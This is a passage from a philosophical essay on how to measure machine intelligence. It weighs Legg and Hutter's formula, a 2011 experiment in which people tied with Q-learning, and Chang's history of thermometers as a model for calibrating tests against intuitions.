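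The opposite position is to trust tasks and distrust formulas. NYU's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games* reports Julian Togelius's finding that people learn unfamiliar video games far faster than any AI model, and suggests that closing this gap may be the truest test of human-level intelligence. (GPT-6 Astra has since closed it for at least one set of games, needing fewer actions than the human baseline on almost all levels of ARC-AGI-3.) The proposal appeals to people because learning a strange game seems to take intelligence. But using it requires deciding how many games are enough, and whether a system that learns quickly and then plays badly beats one that learns slowly and plays well. Those decisions amount to a measure, so someone who trusts only tasks still needs general principles to get from a set of results to a verdict.

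### Reasons for trusting some intuitions more

Some judgements are much narrower than others. "A program that learns from its rewards is more intelligent than one that acts at random" compares two particular agents. "Chess needs general intelligence" is about every possible chess-playing machine, so Deep Blue alone was enough to refute it. We can reasonably be sure of the first judgement while doubting the second. Legg and Hutter checked their formula mainly against easy comparisons, so it may seem to have safer support than a list of tasks does.

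The problem is that many formulas agree with the easy comparisons. Suppose there is one environment at each level of complexity from 1 to 100. One measure, a simplified version of Legg and Hutter's rule, halves the weight at each step up, and another gives every level the same weight.

| Agent | Score with halving weights | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random and earns 0.05 at every level | 0.05 | 0.05 |
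| Earns 1 up to level 20 and 0 above it | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Earns 0.8 at every level | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both measures put the random agent last, so that judgement supports them equally. They disagree about which of the other two is more intelligent, where intuition helps much less. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, describe a similar pair of agents and say the one that solves only the simpler problems is not clearly more intelligent.

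A few easy comparisons fit many measures that give different results elsewhere, just as Legg and Hutter's number series fits both a rule that continues with 10 and one that continues with 58. Choosing the simplest measure that fits is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts Legg and Hutter's formula because of its preference for simplicity, since the choice relies on the same preference.

Some comparisons based on tasks are easy too. Other things being equal, a system that can keep a firm's accounts and learn Portuguese is more capable than one that can only keep the accounts. So this defence supports modest judgements over sweeping ones, whether they are about tasks or measures.

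Another defence is that intuition can be trusted to reject a measure, though not to prove one correct. A measure that gives top marks for doing nothing is clearly wrong, even if nobody knows which measure is right. One example of such a rejection in practice is the C-test, an early test by Hernández-Orallo that used letter series ranked by a formal measure of complexity. One of the easier items was a, d, g, j, which continues with m. People's scores correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test, so the C-test looked successful. Then Sanghi and Dowe's program showed that a machine could specialise in questions of this kind, and the team accepted that the test had important limitations.

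Using intuition only as a veto is consistent, because the same rule applies to tasks and measures. It helps little, though, since it would rule out neither measure in the table. People also disagree about which judgements are strong enough to count as vetoes. Many would reject any measure that could rate Block's lookup machine as highly intelligent, but Legg and Hutter would not.

Finally, the record doesn't clearly favor either kind of intuition. Intuition about tasks failed badly with chess and the Winograd schemas. Intuition about principles has also failed badly, most famously in mathematics, because a principle can seem perfectly clear and still have consequences that nobody has noticed. Gottlob Frege based his account of arithmetic on a principle which implied, roughly, that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it. This seemed obvious until 1902, when Bertrand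 Russell asked about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it were not.

Formal measures of intelligence are too new and too little used to have much of a record. The record for tasks is also more mixed than it looks, because the critics who were right about the Winograd schemas were relying on intuition too. They asked how someone might build a machine for the test. One can ask much the same about a formula, as Leike and Hutter in effect did when they looked for reference machines that would produce absurd scores.

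### A simple learner ties with people

Legg and Hutter's measure might not rank a person above a simple learning program, although this looks like another easy comparison. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but they point out that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They suggest that people's universal intelligence is perhaps "not that high compared to some machine learning algorithms", and say this is difficult to know without experiments.

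Nobody can calculate a person's exact score, but in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) ran a small test based on the same ideas. The player and two characters, called Good and Evil, move between a few connected cells. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. Both repeat the same fixed sequence of moves, and the player has to work out which character is which. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and because the characters differ only in the sign of their rewards, a player who moves at random can expect to average 0.

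Each test consisted of seven environments, with three to nine cells. The smallest lasted 20 steps and the largest 80, and the seven together lasted 350. In the largest, the characters' sequence was about nine moves long on average, so it typically repeated about nine times.

Twenty staff and PhD students from a university department each took a different version of the test, and Q-learning took the same 20 versions. Q-learning keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull for Evil would have given them an unfair hint.

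Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). A test with 20 people can easily miss a small difference, but we can calculate from the published statistics, with 95% confidence, that people's true average was at most about 0.05 higher than Q-learning's.

People and Q-learning both did worse in more complex environments, but complexity correlated more strongly with reward for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26). People might therefore do better than Q-learning in harder games, though Insa-Cabrera and colleagues weren't sure. People had found some of the most complex patterns very difficult, and longer games could favour Q-learning because it needs many steps to learn.

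The conditions also favoured Q-learning. Before the test, the researchers chose its two main settings by trying 400 combinations on random environments, whereas the people had only the instructions. And since the environments were unrelated, people could not use what they learned in one to do better in the next.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues judged the test by whether its results matched their expectations. They wrote that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so the results could not represent the real difference between it and people. In the 2012 paper they said that the test had failed to show "the expected difference in intelligence". But when an earlier experiment distinguished Q-learning from a random agent, as they expected, they took that as a sign that the test was on the right track.

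People often check instruments this way, though it may look like cheating. If a bathroom scale gives a sensible weight for a suitcase and then the same weight for a feather, the owner concludes that the second reading is wrong. She could confirm this with another scale, but there is no established scale for comparing the intelligence of people and machines.

Defenders of universal intelligence could blame the approximation instead. Seven small games are a tiny sample of all computable environments, and Good and Evil never responded to anything the player did. Legg and Hutter distinguish their definition from any practical test of it, and expect every test to have flaws that the definition lacks. That is fair, but if defenders treat every sensible ranking as evidence for the formula and every strange one as a fault in the test, no experiment could count against the formula.

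### Is the test wrong, or the intuition?

Someone who puts theory first would accept the result and give up the intuition that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, arguing that human intelligence is specialised for tasks that mattered for survival and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. It denies that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is objectively good at chess, because ordinary computers can play far better.

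Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk disagree. They say this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They seem to be right about this. The 2011 test is a small example, since 350 steps gave people little time to learn seven unfamiliar worlds.

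But being specialised doesn't make people as unintelligent as Q-learning. Scientists sometimes overrule common opinion, usually with a theory that has already made successful predictions. Universal intelligence has no such record. Much of its support comes from judgements like "a learner is more intelligent than a random agent", and the judgement that people are more intelligent than Q-learning is at least as secure. Someone who gives up the second judgement seems to have little reason to count the first as support for universal intelligence.

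Someone who gives priority to judgements about particular cases would keep the judgement about people and change the test, as Insa-Cabrera and colleagues proposed. They suspected the main problem was the choice of environments. Giving simple environments the highest probability produces very simple patterns and prevents rich interaction. They wanted more environments in which players build on what they already know and deal with others who react to them. In 2012 they added that the games were small enough for Q-learning to store every situation in its table, and had no random noise to interfere with its learning.

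These are plausible criticisms, but researchers who keep changing a test until people win can't use it to find out whether a machine has overtaken people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also worried that moving too far towards knowledge and language would produce a test like the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with no theoretical basis. Researchers can reduce both risks by giving a reason for each change that doesn't depend on who wins. "Players should be able to use what they learned earlier" is a good reason because a designer could have asked for it before seeing any scores. Researchers could then settle on the new test before running it and accept whatever ranking it produced.

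### Adjusting both

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that people don't have to decide in advance whether theory or cases should give way when the two conflict. He was writing about rules of inference. People change a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. In his view, rules and inferences are justified when people have brought them into agreement. John Rawls used the same method for ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result reflective equilibrium.

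Before seeing the 2011 result, someone might have believed four things:

- People are more intelligent than Q-learning.
- Intelligence is the ability to do well in a wide range of environments.
- Simple environments should count for most.
- People will beat a simple program at any unfamiliar game.

The result is strong evidence against the last belief, and she loses very little by giving it up. It also counts somewhat against the third, because a test that favoured simple environments failed to show a difference that she is very sure exists. She could keep the idea of a wide range of environments but give less weight to tiny, unconnected games. She would then accept that Q-learning is about as good as people at such games, and regard skill at them as a small part of intelligence. This seems the most reasonable response, since she keeps her most secure judgement and still learns something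 from the experiment.

A well-known weakness of reflective equilibrium is that a person's rules and judgments can agree with each other and still be wrong. In 1980 Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that some people sincerely accept the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a fair roulette wheel is more likely to land on black after a long run of red, and their bets match this rule. A person's views about intelligence could be just as consistent and just as wrong. The gambler can at least check the rule by recording a few thousand spins, but to check a measure of intelligence, researchers would need to see whether its scores predict anything outside the test.

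Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who worked on the foundations of probability, built a requirement of this sort into his method of explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one for use in science. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies it to intelligence. Carnap thought it made no sense to ask whether such a replacement was strictly right or wrong. The question is whether it is satisfactory, and he gave four criteria for judging that:

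- **Similarity.** In most cases where people used the old concept, they can use the new one.
- **Exactness.** The rules for using the new concept are precise.
- **Fruitfulness.** Scientists can use it to state many general laws.
- **Simplicity.** It is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Carnap's example was the word "fish", which once covered whales and dolphins because they live in the sea. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes them. The new concept is less similar to ordinary usage but much more useful for stating general facts about animals.

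The 2011 test is exact and fairly simple, but it ranks people level with Q-learning, which is far from how we ordinarily use the word "intelligent". Carnap would allow that if the test were useful enough to scientists. Chen suggests checking whether subjects who do better in the test are also likely to do better in similar real-world situations, though somebody still has to decide which situations are similar enough to count. People and Q-learning might also tie on other small, repetitive problems, such as learning which of three routes to work is quickest, but they clearly wouldn't tie on most of what a university department does. For example, unlike the people in the experiment, Q-learning couldn't read the instructions. This is a good reason to reject the test as a measure of general intelligence, and it depends on what people and programs can do, not on what anyone calls intelligent.

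Applying the criterion of similarity also involves judgements about cases. Chen objects that definitions based on adapting to an environment, among which he includes Legg and Hutter's, are too broad. Some viruses can infect several species, and tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, survive freezing and high pressure. The objection depends on the intuition that viruses and tardigrades are not intelligent. It works against a loose phrase like "the ability to adapt", but less well against Legg and Hutter's formula, because a tardigrade would do badly in almost any game that rewarded it for learning a pattern.

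Chen compares six existing definitions and prefers his own, which combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions. Someone else could apply the same four criteria and choose differently, because Carnap ranked only simplicity below the rest and didn't say how much similarity to give up for a given gain in fruitfulness. Still, the criteria can help two people who disagree about a definition find out whether they differ about how well it fits ordinary usage or about how much that fit matters.

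Another possibility is that "intelligence" has two meanings, as Carnap thought "probability" did. He found that people who argued about probability were often talking about two different things: how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run. He thought no single concept could cover both. Intelligence, similarly, can mean how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar from scratch, or how much it can do with everything it has learned. Q-learning could match people in the first sense, at least in very small worlds, and be far behind in the second. Chen wants one definition for both people and machines because he expects a word with two meanings to cause misunderstandings. That is a fair worry, but if there are two abilities, a single score for both would cause misunderstandings too.

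### Giving up the word "intelligence"

Some researchers would rather stop trying to measure intelligence. *On the Measure of a Model* separates three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should do well across many tasks (*generality*), that a fixed set of tasks can represent its ability (*stability*), and that a real property called intelligence explains its success (*realism*). The paper keeps only generality, which it defines as a system's expected performance over a distribution of tasks.

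In one of the paper's examples, three engineers each set out to build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports. The second decides that only handball and badminton matter, and her robot can't play polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and never finds one that fits. The example shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden ability, though it doesn't show that no such ability exists. The paper accepts that intelligence may be real but argues that evaluators don't need it, since overlap between tasks could explain why success at one goes with success at another.

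This approach removes the puzzle about Q-learning. Q-learning performs about as well as people when averaged over Insa-Cabrera and colleagues' games, and far worse when averaged over office work. These claims conflict only if someone insists on asking whether Q-learning or people are more intelligent.

But renaming the property doesn't remove the need for intuition, because somebody still has to choose the distribution of tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* calls for a diverse and representative sample but doesn't settle what the sample should represent. If it should represent all computable tasks, the problem of how to weight them returns. If it should represent the tasks people care about, someone has to say which people and how much they care.

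The paper also gives a statistical argument for testing many tasks, which is partly right. If evaluators choose tasks at random from the distribution, more tasks give a more reliable average. But the paper also claims that the error shrinks with the number of tasks *multiplied by* the number of questions in each, which doesn't follow from its own derivation. Suppose a model's true scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 25 tasks, the standard error of its average is at least 20/√25, or 4 points, even with a million questions on every task, because extra questions don't reduce the error from sampling only 25 tasks.

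Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This definition emphasizes usefulness, but it depends heavily on what counts as important. A hospital can choose its own tests without a theory of intelligence because it can say what it needs from a system, but it is much harder to say what is important for everyone.

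Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no system with limited resources could do well in every computable environment. This objection is weaker, because a measure can be useful even if no agent can get a perfect score, and Legg and Hutter's formula can in principle rank two very limited agents.

### The thermometer as a precedent

Temperature is a property that scientists could at first only feel and later learned to measure. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they did it in his book *Inventing Temperature*, which a set of NYU course notes with the same title summarises. Early thermometer makers needed fixed points, meaning things that were always at the same temperature. In 1688 Joachim Dalencé suggested the melting point of butter, and in 1701 Isaac Newton used melting snow and the heat of blood. But they needed a thermometer to check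 that blood was always equally warm, and they couldn't mark a scale on one without fixed points.

They got out of this circle in stages. People could feel that some things were hotter than others, and they noticed that liquids expanded in things that felt hotter. They used this to build the thermoscope, which shows which of two things is hotter but gives no numbers. Using thermoscopes, they could look for good fixed points, which then allowed them to make thermometers with a numbered scale.

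People then used the instruments to correct the sense of touch that had guided their makers. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope shows that this water is the same temperature throughout. Chang's principle is that a new standard should agree with the old one as far as plausible, but can overrule it in particular cases.

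Scientists also used the instruments to correct the fixed points. Boiling water had seemed an obvious choice, but in the 1770s Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water and found that it then boiled at 112.2°C. Scientists eventually replaced the boiling point with the temperature of the steam. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast explains it, inquiry begins from an imperfect position and uses its own results to correct that position.

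Chang's principle helps with the tie between people and Q-learning. The hands misjudged the lukewarm water because one had just been in hot water and the other in cold. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why we would be wrong to think people more intelligent than Q-learning. Human blind spots might explain why people overrate themselves, but not why people can write a program like Q-learning while Q-learning can't write anything. It is better to suspect the measure that produced the tie, as we would suspect a thermometer that gave the same reading for snow and soup.

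The history also includes a good parallel for measures that agree only on easy cases. *Inventing Temperature* gives readings for thermometers filled with different liquids. All of them read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly as it got hotter, scientists would have needed to know the true temperature already.

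In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault made progress without a theory of heat by requiring all thermometers of one type to agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the kind of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 354 and another 360.5. Air thermometers passed, since two filled with air at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees up to 340°C.

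AI researchers could apply Regnault's test to universal intelligence by checking whether versions of Legg and Veness's test in very different programming languages ranked the same agents in the same order. Different rankings would be a serious problem for the measure. Agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive because, as Chang points out about thermometers, two kinds of test could each give consistent results and still disagree with each other.

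The comparison with temperature fails in some important ways. The liquids in the table gave different values for how much hotter one thing was than another, but they all gave the same order from coldest to hottest. Rival measures of intelligence can rank two agents in opposite orders. An experimenter can also check a thermometer by leaving a hot object and a cold one in contact until they reach the same temperature, then confirming that it gives the same reading for both. Nobody knows how to make a person and a program equally intelligent in order to check a test. Developers also work hard to raise their models' scores, whereas the objects a thermometer measures aren't trained to get a good reading.

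Temperature eventually got a theory, statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the behaviour of large numbers of particles. In *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?*, Skow argues that this theory provides the only strong reason to believe in facts about *how much* hotter one thing is than another, and that scientists had only weak reasons before it. They had long been making better thermometers by then, so a lack of theory need not stop people from improving their measures of intelligence. But the makers of thermometers were lucky that their different instruments were responding to a single quantity. If intelligence turns out to be several abilities that occur together in people but not in machines, adjusting the tests and the intuitions to each other may never produce a single scale.
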